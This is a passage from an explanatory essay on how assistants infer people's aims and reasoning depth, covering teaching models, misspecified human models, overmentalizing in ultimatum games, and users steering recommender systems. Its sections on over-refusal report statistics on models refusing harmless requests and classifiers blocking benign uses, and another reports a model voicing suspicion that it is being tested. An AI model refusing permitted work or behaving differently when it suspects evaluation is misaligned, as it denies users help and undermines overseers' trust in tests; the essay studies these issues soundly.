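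Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on demonstrations from a coloured-tile game. Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 people either to just play the game or to also teach a learner. The assistant had to work out which of the three colours were safe, so there were eight possible answers. It started by treating all eight as equally likely, updated their probabilities after every step, and guessed the most probable one.

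The literal assistant assumed that people tend to take steps that lead to more points. The teaching-aware assistant assumed that they also value steps that make a literal observer more confident of the truth. Milli and Dragan gave both assistants the settings that Ho and colleagues had found best matched the demonstrations.

As the ranking predicts, the teaching-aware assistant did significantly worse with people who were only playing than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. But the literal assistant also did slightly better than the teaching-aware one with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching-aware assistant should have had an advantage here, and it did when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the teaching model exactly. The people must therefore have been teaching in some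 way that the model did not capture.

The teaching-aware assistant may have done poorly with real people partly because some of them weren't teaching. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach, but for only 10.3 per cent of those who were just playing. Milli and Dragan therefore simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest acted literally. The teaching-aware assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The teaching-aware assistant was still more accurate, so literal players among the teachers explain only part of its poor result.

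People might also switch between teaching and playing within a single demonstration. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which each step follows the teaching model with probability α and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the group best and predicted the demonstrations far better than either pure model. Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 improved the predictions greatly, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the steps people took, and mixing in a little of the other model corrects that.

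The teaching-aware assistant inferred the safe colours no more accurately with the mixture model than without it. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that a literal reading is less sensitive to these departures.

This evidence comes from one small game and one model of teaching, so it doesn't show that assistants should ignore teaching altogether. Ho and colleagues' human observers did slightly better when they expected communication, perhaps because their idea of how people teach is more accurate than the model.

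### Better predictions, worse inferences

It may seem odd that a better model of people's behaviour did not help the assistant infer what they knew. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how this can happen. Suppose an assistant has nine records of people's aims and movements. Three people had aim A: two of them turned left and one went straight on. Six had aim B: two went straight on and four turned right. Two models of these people agree about A but not about B:

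| Chance of each movement | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Aim B, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Aim B, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the records exactly. It gives the nine movements a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, four times model 2's 0.0008.

Now suppose the assistant sees only the movements and has to infer the aims, starting with A and B equally likely. Both models identify the aim of anyone who turned left or right, so only the three people who went straight on matter. One of them had aim A and two had aim B. Model 1 gives each aim a probability of 1/2, so the combined probability of the right answers is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, so the combined probability is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148. Model 2 predicts behaviour less well but infers aims better.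 (Milli and Dragan's paper has an exponent of 3 in place of the 2. That would give 0.099 and reverse the result, but only two of the people who went straight on had aim B.)

The example depends on a second mistake, which is that the assistant starts with equal odds although B is twice as common in the records. Model 2's error happens to compensate for this. With the correct starting odds, model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. An assistant with the right starting odds and a perfect model of behaviour would make the best possible inferences on average.

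But no assistant has a perfect model of its users, and an imperfect one can predict their messages well by getting irrelevant details right. Suppose that nine in ten users end their messages with "thanks", regardless of what they want. Half of users want a short answer, and 60 per cent of these write "quick question", compared with 40 per cent of the others. A model that captures only how often people write "thanks" gives a typical message a probability of about 0.36, but it can't distinguish the users who want a short answer. A model that captures only the link between "quick question" and wanting a short answer gives a typical message a probability of about 0.26, but it correctly identifies what 60 per cent of users want.

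One remedy is to judge a model of people by how well an assistant can infer their aims with it. Milli and Dragan point out that fitting a model this way is harder, because it requires comparing every possible aim for each piece of behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer aims directly from behaviour.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared models of people used to train robots for highway driving and for handing over objects. No common measure of how well a model reproduced human behaviour consistently picked out the models that trained the best robots. The robot trained with a given model was not always the best at dealing with that model. A developer who chooses between a literal and a teaching model by how well each predicts users could therefore pick the less useful one.

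### How far a small error can go

An assistant can model a person wrongly in ways other than mistaking a literal human for a teaching one. A teaching-aware assistant also has more to get wrong, because its model of the human includes her model of a literal assistant, which includes a model of a literal human. Researchers disagree about how much small errors in such models matter.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analysed the most common models of how behaviour reflects aims. They concluded that even very mild errors in these models can lead to very large errors in the aims an algorithm infers.

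*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an algorithm can badly misjudge a person's aims even when its model predicts her behavior almost exactly. But the proof constructs a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the algorithm observes, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

They also identified a condition that limits the damage. Roughly, as one aim becomes stronger, an action that has started to lose its appeal must not regain it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. If both the person and the model meet a precise version of this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred aims is at most (2/c) × D, where D is the average gap between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour, and c measures how strongly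 the condition holds.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with 10 people who landed a simulated spacecraft. Many crashed because they misjudged gravity, so an algorithm that assumed near-perfect piloting gave wrong estimates of where they were trying to land. The estimates improved steadily as Hong and colleagues made the algorithm's model of the pilots more realistic.

This result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's. Better predictions lower the limit on how wrong the assistant can be, but an improvement in the model may not bring it closer to the truth. Models of teaching may also fail to meet the condition.

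*Human irrationality* (2021) compared an algorithm that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed the person's choices were rational apart from noise. The wrong assumption harmed the algorithm's inferences far more than differences between the kinds of irrationality did.

For example, someone who looks only four moves ahead might walk towards a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off. An algorithm that assumes she compared the two rewards concludes that the distant one can't be much better. An assistant could make this mistake about planning depth even if it were right about how deeply she reasons about other minds.

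### When the assistant can ask

The assistants in these examples have to act on what they infer. An assistant that can also ask questions can avoid some errors, but asking has a downside. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this trade-off in a building game. A speaker asks for a stack of blocks but sometimes leaves out their colour or number. The natural guess is that the new stack should match the last one. One speaker, Pia, leaves something out only when this guess is right. When the other speaker, Lisa, leaves something out, the guess is right in 4 of 12 cases.

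A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a question costs 5. An assistant that trusts every omission treats both speakers like Pia, while one that always asks treats them both like Lisa. If the assistant builds correctly whenever it has the right information, its average score for each incomplete instruction is:

| | Pia | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the omission and guesses | 10 | −3.3 |
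| Always asks | 5 | 5 |

The assistant loses 8.3 points if it overestimates how much thought Lisa has put in, and 5 if it underestimates how much Pia has. Guessing is better on average only if more than 62.5 per cent of speakers are like Pia. As in the grass example, the assistant that assumes less about the speaker has the better worst case.

The language models in the study did not adapt their questions to the speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked both speakers questions almost every time, while GPT-5.1 rarely asked either of them any. As a result, Gemini asked Pia questions whose answers it could have guessed, and GPT-5.1 built structures that Lisa hadn't meant. How much these errors matter depends on the study's fixed penalty for asking a question. For a user in a hurry, a question about something obvious may be worse than a mistake she can easily undo.

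## How overestimating depth leads to suspicion

In the examples so far, an assistant that overestimated how much a person had planned got the task wrong, either ruling out grass that was fine to walk on or building the wrong stack of blocks. The same mistake can give it a false idea of the person it serves. If it believes that she chose her words with its reaction in mind, and it can't see how they help, it may conclude that she is trying to mislead it.

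Alon and colleagues call this overmentalizing. In their example, a friend doesn't wave back because he hasn't seen you. You could instead suppose that he saw you and ignored you, or even that he followed you to that street to upset you by pretending not to see you. All three explanations fit what he did, but the second and third credit him with thoughts about you that he never had. Since those thoughts have to account for a snub, they are unfriendly.

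A level-3 player in the level-k model is especially prone to overestimating how deeply others reason, because she assumes everyone else is at level 2. When she meets someone at level 0, she looks for a plan that doesn't exist.

### A simple offer and a deep receiver

Alon and colleagues simulated this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way. If it refuses, neither gets anything. There were five kinds of player:

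| Player | Level | How it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Random sender | 0 | Makes any offer with equal probability, whatever the receiver does |
| Threshold sender | 0 | Opens with nothing and offers more only after a refusal |
| Level-1 receiver | 1 | Believes the sender is one of the two above |
| Strategic sender | 2 | Believes the receiver is at level 1, and tries to mislead it |
| Level-3 receiver | 3 | Believes the sender is either strategic or random |

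The level-1 receiver can usually recognise a threshold sender from its first offer. Suppose offers come in steps of 0.1 and the receiver initially considers the random sender and two kinds of threshold sender equally likely. A random sender opens with 0 one time in 11, while a threshold sender almost always does. After an opening offer of 0, the probability that the sender is random therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/23, or about 4 per cent. The receiver then refuses offers until they are good enough. If the sender instead seems random, refusing achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts anything above its own minimum.

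The strategic sender exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make. This convinces the level-1 receiver that the sender is random. The sender then offers as little as it can. The receiver keeps believing the sender is random, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of identical low offers as any other particular run.

The level-3 receiver recognises the disguise and bluffs in return, refusing low offers as a receiver with a higher minimum would. This pushes the more demanding kind of strategic sender to offer more. The sender still earns more than the receiver, because the game favours senders, but its advantage shrinks. Extra depth therefore protects a receiver against a sender who really is deceiving it.

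The same receiver does badly with simple senders. It needs 5 rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with 2 for the level-1 receiver, because a strategic sender might also make random offers to disguise itself.

The level-3 receiver loses more when it misjudges a threshold sender. The threshold sender opens by offering nothing, whereas a strategic sender would start higher. The receiver's only other model is of a random sender, so it concludes that the sender is random and accepts most of the offers. The threshold sender then has no reason to improve them, and the receiver never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

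Suppose that, in a simplified version of the game with twelve rounds, the sender first offers nothing, raises its offer by 0.1 after each refusal, up to 0.5, and repeats any offer that the receiver accepts. A level-1 receiver refuses five times and then accepts 0.5 in each of the remaining seven rounds, so both players earn 3.5. A level-3 receiver that refuses only the opening offer accepts 0.1 eleven times. It earns 1.1, which is 2.4 less than the level-1 receiver, and the sender earns 9.9.

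So the receiver's mistake costs the receiver but benefits the sender. The pair's total rises from 7 to 11 because less money is lost to refusals. A user would not benefit from an assistant's mistake in this way, because the two share an aim and she also loses out when the assistant fails to learn something.

Alon and colleagues describe the deep receiver as wrongly believing in malicious trickery. That fits its slowness to recognise the random sender, but in the case where it loses more, it has concluded that nothing it does will make a difference. An assistant could make the same mistake by deciding that a user is being vague on purpose and will never explain what she wants. It would then stop asking and never find out that she would have answered.

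These results also depend on how closely the senders' offers reflect their aims. When Alon and colleagues made the senders' choices much noisier, the level-3 receiver still overestimated a random sender's depth, but it took the sender to be generous and prone to error rather than malicious. An assistant that allows for typing errors and careless phrasing should likewise find fewer reasons for suspicion, even if it overestimates how much a user thinks about the assistant.

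Alon and colleagues propose overmentalizing as an explanation of paranoia, but they simulated players and did not test people. They predict that people prone to paranoia will overestimate how deeply simple partners reason and will be slow to correct that estimate, but will do as well as anyone against deceptive partners.

### Allowing for simpler people

The obvious remedy is to let a player consider every level below her own. Alon and colleagues suggest the mixture of levels from Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy, which would let a level-3 receiver recognise a threshold sender. Even a little doubt that the sender is strategic could be enough. Suppose we ignore the random sender, and the receiver initially gives a 10 per cent probability to a threshold sender and 90 per cent to a strategic one. If a threshold sender always opens with 0 and a strategic sender does so one time in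 50, an opening offer of 0 raises the probability of a threshold sender to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 85 per cent.

Tracking several levels at once and planning for all of them takes more computation, and the receiver must also track a strategic sender's beliefs. But the receiver doesn't need a new model of the threshold sender, because it already uses one to represent what a strategic sender thinks a level-1 receiver believes. It just never applies that model to the sender it is facing.

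Most people seem able to consider several levels, as Buergi and colleagues' participants did when they adapted to different programs. Alon and colleagues also suggest that a player could reduce her depth after learning that her partner isn't trying to deceive her, but they did not simulate either remedy.

Some of the same researchers have worked on the opposite problem, in which a receiver reasons too shallowly to understand the sender deceiving it. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) gave a level-1 receiver an alarm. The receiver checks whether the offers and its own earnings are consistent with any of the senders it knows about. If they aren't, it refuses to cooperate for the rest of the game. A strategic sender that knows about the alarm has to behave better to avoid setting it off. With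 one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

A stricter alarm also goes off for senders that really are random, and the receiver loses money by refusing their harmless offers. Alon, Barnby and colleagues warn that an overactive alarm could produce behaviour resembling paranoia without any excess depth. Partners who are simpler or more generous than the receiver expects can also set it off. An assistant that notices something odd about a user has learned only that its model of her is wrong. Asking her a question would usually do less damage than refusing to cooperate.

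### Refusing harmless requests

Alon and colleagues set the depth of each simulated player, so they know that excess depth caused the receiver's losses. Nobody sets a language model's depth directly, so similar behaviour in a model may have another cause. Standard tests of theory of mind don't help much, because they make the required depth obvious, which a user's message rarely does. In *Mind Your Theory*, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at recognising how many layers of belief a test question called for.

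The most studied possible example is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a request that sounds harmful but isn't. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. An assistant could refuse because it thinks the user is disguising a plan to hurt a snake, or because the wording resembles that of requests it has learned to refuse. The paper favours the second explanation, and describes how training a model to refuse harmful requests more often can also make it refuse similar-sounding harmless ones more often.

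Rewording the question can help distinguish the two explanations. If the words are the problem, the assistant should answer "How do I stop a Python process?" An assistant that suspects the user might be wary of that version too, since someone with something to hide would choose innocent words.

Refusal rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge responses. GPT-5.1 was told that each request was benign and asked only whether the response was an unwarranted refusal, so its judgments don't show why the tested model refused.

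Refusal rates for harmless requests vary widely. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken requests, using harmless requests that seemed harmful. Gemini 2.5 refused 66 per cent of them on average, Qwen3-Omni 49 per cent and MiMo-V2-Omni 45 per cent. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that three models from Anthropic refused between 0.05 and 0.23 per cent of benign requests on sensitive topics. The requests differed too much for these figures to rank the models. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of openly available models, concludes that such rates depend heavily on the test's design, the mix of prompts and the choice of judge.

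Two of these results could reflect excess depth, but both have other possible explanations. Every model in *AOR-Bench* refused less often when it also received a written description of the background. The description would reassure a suspicious assistant, but it would also help one that had missed the context in the recording. Claude Opus 4.5 refused more benign requests when it could reason at length before answering. It may have used the extra time to imagine hidden motives, or to find more rules that might apply.

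Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that the models' internal activity at the end of the user's instruction reflected whether the instruction was harmful, while activity at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, reflected whether the model was going to refuse.

The researchers then altered the activity directly. When they pushed it in the direction associated with harm, the models began to judge harmless instructions as harmful. When they pushed it in the direction associated with refusal, the models tended to refuse harmless instructions but generally still answered no when asked whether those instructions could cause harm.

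A model can therefore refuse a request it has internally classified as harmless, so at least some over-refusal does not come from misreading the user's intentions. Even a model that classifies a request as harmful need not infer that the user means harm, since she may not know that her question is dangerous.

### Caution without suspicion

An assistant can also have good reason to refuse someone it believes to be innocent. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question about a virus wants to cause harm, and the assistant can't tell which one, so it has to give them all the same response. If an answer is worth one unit to each innocent person, refusing all 10,000 loses 9,999 units of benefit. Refusing is still the better choice if it prevents more than 9,999 units of harm.

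Anthropic gives this kind of reason for some of its restrictions. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses, because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

For the earlier Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* reports that roughly 5 per cent of queries trigger the safeguards, although the vast majority of requests are not malicious. If one query in 1,000 were malicious and the safeguards caught every one, 49 of every 50 queries they stopped would still be harmless. A user whose harmless query is stopped may feel accused, but the cause is a threshold the company chose, and explaining it doesn't require assuming any belief about her reasoning.

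A model can become more cautious without refusing more harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while responding safely to most harmful single requests. A model that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can make fewer errors of both kinds, whatever it assumes about how deeply users reason.

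### Taking a user for a tester

A tester writes a message to see how the assistant will react. If someone sends an odd request only because she has an odd problem, an assistant that mistakes her for a tester overestimates the depth of her reasoning. It may then treat a real emergency as invented, or write its answer for an examiner instead of for her.

Some models do voice suspicions of this kind. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 said it might be in a test more often than recent models such as Opus 4.7 did. Results from Petri, an automated testing tool, showed the opposite, but Anthropic was confident that they were wrong. Opus 4.8 was being tested both times, so its suspicion was correct. The finding doesn't show how often it would suspect an ordinary user.

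A model that recognises tests well could still be wrong about most of the people it suspects. Suppose it suspects 90 per cent of real tests and 2 per cent of ordinary conversations. If half of its conversations are tests, as might happen during development, 98 per cent of its suspicions are correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, about 4 per cent are correct.

A model could make such mistakes without reasoning about the user. It could learn that tests tend to feature tidy scenarios and invented companies, and react to those features as it might to the word "kill". To show that the model was overestimating depth, researchers would need evidence that its suspicion depends on what it thinks the user is trying to find out.

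### Explaining why someone didn't reply

People also ask assistants to explain the behaviour of others, such as a friend who didn't wave or a colleague who left a message unanswered. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, gave eight language models 604 short stories about ambiguous social episodes and asked for plausible explanations. In some versions, the narrator also described symptoms of depression or social anxiety. Another model classified the explanations in the responses:

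| Share of first explanations | No symptoms mentioned | Depression | Social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| Positive | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| Negative about the narrator | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Positive about the narrator | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Stated with high certainty | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The models gave more negative explanations than positive ones, especially when the narrator mentioned depression. When the narrator mentioned no symptoms, most explanations were neutral. In both cases, the models presented most of their explanations as possibilities. They also described the narrator more favorably than the situation as a whole. These results differ greatly from the deep receiver's fixed belief. The eight models, which include Llama 3.3 and Mistral 7B, are also weaker than today's best assistants.

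The models became more certain when the narrator kept asking about the same episode. Fong and colleagues had her return to it three more times without adding any facts, and then ask for a clearer answer. That last request would naturally produce a firmer reply, so they also tried it without the earlier conversation, and the models were less certain. Fong and colleagues suggest that the models may take repeated questions as a sign that the narrator is unhappy with uncertainty, and try to please her. Even if so, the models may have learned this as a habit in training, without working out what she wants.

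The study doesn't measure how much thought the models attribute to the other person, because an unkind explanation can be shallow and a kind one deep. The friend who doesn't wave has at least four possible explanations:

| | Kind or neutral | Unkind |
|---|---|---|
| He wasn't thinking about you | He didn't see you | He is rude to everyone |
| He was thinking about how you would react | He thought you would rather be left alone | He wanted you to feel ignored |

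Fong and colleagues counted explanations by column. To find out whether assistants overestimate depth, researchers would have to count them by row, using episodes in which they know what the other person was thinking.

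## How underestimating depth leads to misread plans

An assistant that underestimates how deeply a person reasons makes the opposite mistake to a suspicious one. It treats behaviour she planned around the system as only an expression of taste, or a slip. The clearest examples come from services that recommend songs and videos. Their algorithms usually learn from behaviour as a literal assistant would, at level 1, so a user who chooses her clicks with the algorithm in mind is at level 2.

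### Rating songs for the algorithm

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) argue in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that a person's reaction to a song rarely depends on the song alone, because users can be strategic. Developers commonly assume that the algorithm that picked the song has no effect on the reaction. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways.

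Each participant listened for two sessions of five minutes and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, some participants were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others were told that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and the rest were told nothing new. In fact, the player chose songs at random for everyone, so the groups heard much the same music.

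Participants rated 11.7 songs on average if they thought ratings mattered most, and 6.4 if they thought listening time did. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent about 18 per cent less time on each song. They were probably hurrying through the songs to give the algorithm more data, but a system that took the skips at face value would conclude that they were harder to please.

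A wish to please the experimenters might explain some of these results, but not all of them. Participants told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer ratings than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. Those told nothing were presumably already rating songs partly to influence the algorithm. The prospect of recommendations also led to 4.7 extra ratings from people who used music services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 from others, which fits the idea that people reason a step further when doing so benefits them.

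The experiment shows that people adjust how much they tell an algorithm, but it doesn't show that they tell it anything false. The evidence for false ratings comes from a follow-up survey. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, in the hope of hearing more punk, and explained, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another sometimes left the room while something they disliked was playing, to keep YouTube from pigeonholing them. About 47 per cent of participants described steering the services they normally use, 28 per cent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These shares are rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers ten times and the results varied a lot.

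### Skipping a video you like

Suppose a user comes across a cat video that she would enjoy. She believes that if she watches it, 12 of her next 20 videos will be about cats, and that if she skips it, only 2 will. Suppose also that this video and the next two cat videos are worth 1 point each to her. After that she would be tired of cats, and each one would be worth 0.2. Any other video is worth 0.6.

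| | This video | Next 20 videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches it and gets 12 cat videos | 1 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| She skips it and gets 2 cat videos | 0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| She skips it and gets no cat videos | 0 | 12 | 12 |

So she skips it. A system that takes the skip literally will infer that she doesn't care for cats and may stop showing them. That is better for her than a flood of them, but worse than the two she wanted.

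How much the system can learn from a skip depends on how many people skip for this reason. Suppose half of all users like cat videos, and these fans skip 10 per cent of them while everyone else skips 90 per cent. After one skip, the probability that the user is a fan is 10 per cent. But if 40 per cent of fans always skip to avoid a flood of them, the probability is 34 per cent.

People may also skip things they like so that the system doesn't classify them as a different kind of user. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, model a platform that tracks what a new user chooses during a trial period, then settles on one kind of video to recommend. In their example, majority users like all majority videos, most mainstream videos and no minority videos. Minority users like most minority videos, most mainstream videos and no majority videos. The platform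 recommends minority videos to anyone who watched at least one of them during the trial, or who watched nothing at all. Everyone else gets majority videos.

Let "most" mean 90 per cent. The trial is so short that a minority user who watches everything she likes watches only 0.3 mainstream and 0.3 minority videos on average. In the model these numbers follow a Poisson distribution, so she has a 74 per cent chance (e^−0.3) of watching no minority video and a 26 per cent chance of watching at least one mainstream video. Both happen 19 per cent of the time, and the platform then recommends videos she never likes. The right recommendations are worth 1.8 points to her, so she loses about 0.35 points on average from this risk. If she skips every mainstream video, she removes the risk and loses only 0.3 points.

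Haupt and colleagues also conclude that she will watch minority videos she doesn't like. In this example that gains her nothing, because skipping the other two kinds already gets her the right recommendations. But in a survey of 100 TikTok users in the United States, about 60 per cent said they tried to shape their feeds, and some of them reported watching or liking videos that didn't interest them in order to see more of the same kind.

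This steering can also affect other people. If every minority user skips mainstream videos, a platform that takes viewing choices at face value will classify the whole group as disliking them. Haupt and colleagues proved that, when there are two types of user, a person who distorts what she watches would be no worse off, and possibly better off, if others of her type stopped distorting what they watch.

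A platform that knows the mix of users and anticipates their steering does at least as well as one that takes their choices at face value. Most platforms have little data that steering hasn't affected, so Haupt and colleagues also suggest simpler remedies. A platform could promise to ignore what people do with mainstream videos, so that users gain nothing by skipping them. In the example, this would make minority users harder to recognise, because skipping was one of the ways the platform identified them. The platform could also rely more on buttons such as "show me less of this", which users can press without giving up a video. Buttons may also be unreliable, though, since Cen and colleagues found in a survey that people also press "like" for songs they dislike.

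### False answers that help

People can improve a system's results by steering it, even when the system doesn't detect the steering. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) had 21 people help a program find the highest point of a curve. The participants could see the whole curve, but the program could only request the height at one point at a time. It chose the point where its estimate of the height plus its uncertainty was greatest. Participants could give any answer, so if the program requested the height of low ground near the highest peak, they could exaggerate it to draw the search toward the peak.

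The program treated every answer as true. Even so, it found higher points, and faster, than with correct answers. The answers were off by an average of 19.7 on a scale from 0 (the truth) to 100 (the largest distortion possible on the screen), and moderate distortion seemed to work best. Only two participants got worse results than correct answers did, and one of them had misunderstood the task.

Most of these people had a technical background, and the screen showed them the program's current estimates. In a small pilot without that display, people were much worse at steering. A user can only steer well if she understands fairly accurately how the program learns.

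Colella and colleagues did not test a system that expects steering, but some of them had already done so in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018). That system searches for a target word by asking whether other words are relevant to it. Suppose the target is "violin" and the system asks about "trumpet". A trumpet isn't much like a violin, but "yes" will keep the search among musical instruments, whereas "no" might move it to furniture. A literal system takes "yes" to mean that trumpets are relevant. A system that expects steering works out which words it would probably ask about after each answer, and concludes that the target is closer to the words that would follow "yes".

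In simulations, a system that took answers literally found relevant words faster when the user steered it, and a system built to expect steering did better still. But when the user answered plainly, the system built to expect steering did markedly worse than the literal one. Peltola and colleagues therefore built a version that estimated from the answers which kind of user it had. With either kind, it did about as well as a system given the user's type from the start.

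They then tried this version with ten students and researchers, each of whom helped the system look for 20 words. It found more relevant words than the literal system did, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. The participants knew their job was to help the system find the word quickly, which probably encouraged them to steer. The gain might be smaller with users who had no such goal.

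### Helping the system or hiding from it

People can give false answers even when their aims don't conflict with the system's. Colella's participants did so while having exactly the same goal as the program. The minority user in Haupt and colleagues' model also shares the platform's aim, but she hides some of her tastes because the platform will misunderstand her if she doesn't.

One way to tell cooperation from conflict is to ask whether the user would be better or worse off if the system knew the reasons for her actions.

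| What the user does | What a literal system concludes | What happens if it knows the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a song she hates by a band she loves | She likes the song | She hears more of the band and not that song |
| Skips a cat video to avoid a flood | She dislikes cat videos | She gets a few cat videos |
| Opens a private window to look up something embarrassing | Nothing | She loses her privacy |
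| Skips videos that she finds hard to stop watching | They bore her | It depends on what the platform wants |

A system that understands steering better is good for its users only if it also works toward their aims. The platform in the last row can use what it has learned to show the viewer fewer of these videos if it is designed to satisfy her, or more of them if it is designed to keep her watching for as long as possible.

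People also have reasons for secrecy other than conflict. One person in Cen and colleagues' survey used a private window just to check things without affecting their recommendations, and probably wouldn't have minded the service knowing why. Someone with an embarrassing question might mind, though she means the service no harm.

A company that doesn't account for steering can also misjudge its own changes. Cen and colleagues describe a new algorithm that gets more clicks than the old one. The company may conclude that people prefer it, when they are clicking more to correct its suggestions.

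People can use the same kind of knowledge to steer a language model. A user might call a small error "critical" because the assistant ignored her the last time she mentioned one. She might ask for 20 slogans because she expects the first 10 to be dull, or ask for a report one section at a time because long answers tend to be shallow. An assistant that takes her literally treats the error as an emergency, gives every slogan equal care, and repeats the background in each section. The studies of music and video services don't measure how often people do this with language models, so their percentages don't apply here.

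Someone with a harmful aim can also split a request so that no single part reveals the aim. From one part alone, the assistant may be unable to tell that person from the user with the report, but it can ask what the parts are for. The user with the report has good reason to answer, because the assistant will write better sections once it knows. Since someone with a harmful aim has a reason to lie, the assistant can't rely on the answer alone when a request is dangerous.

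When a user tries to steer the assistant, it also has to interpret her actions based on how she thinks it works, even if she is wrong. In Cen and colleagues' study, participants tried to steer an algorithm that wasn't choosing their songs. If a user thinks writing in capitals makes the assistant more careful, her capitals show which parts of her request matter to her, whether or not they have any effect.

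### Moves that pay off later

A plan can be hard to recognise even when it has nothing to do with the assistant. Suppose a user converts 12 carefully formatted reports to plain text because she is about to run a script that searches them all at once and can't read the formatted versions. An assistant that considers only the conversion may think she has made a mistake and offer to restore the formatting, or it may note that she prefers plain text. In both cases it has underestimated her planning depth.

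More varied evidence would help. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that infers from demonstrations which decisions are part of a longer strategy, and the method became more accurate as the demonstrations became more varied. If an assistant had also seen the user leave a report formatted when she didn't need to search it, the assistant would be less likely to think she simply likes plain text.

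Overestimating planning depth causes the opposite problem, because a failed plan can look like the pursuit of a different aim. Suppose a player in a maze has one key and wants the blue gem. She uses the key on the nearest door, then finds a second door behind it and realises she should have collected more keys first.

Suppose an observer initially considers the blue and red gems equally likely to be her goal, and that a player who wanted the red gem would open that door 10 per cent of the time, by mistake. A player who wanted the blue gem and had planned the whole route might open it only 2 per cent of the time. An observer who sees her open the door and assumes complete planning would therefore give blue a probability of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.1), or 17 per cent. But a player who wanted the blue gem and looked only a few moves ahead might open it 70 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes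 that would give blue a probability of 88 per cent.

### Inferring aims from limited planners

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer that assumes people do limited planning. In its model, a person explores a limited number of positions, heads for one that looks promising, and plans again from there. The limit varies at random, averaging about 38 positions in their main settings. The observer generates several partial plans for each possible aim. As the person moves, it gives more weight to the plans that match their moves and extends plans that run out.

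A standard method treats each move as a noisy choice by someone who has already worked out how good every option is. When a player turns back to fetch a key she had passed, this method treats the return as a few random steps and keeps predicting that she wants the gem she seemed to be heading for. The new observer infers that she has revised her plan and switches its prediction to the blue gem.

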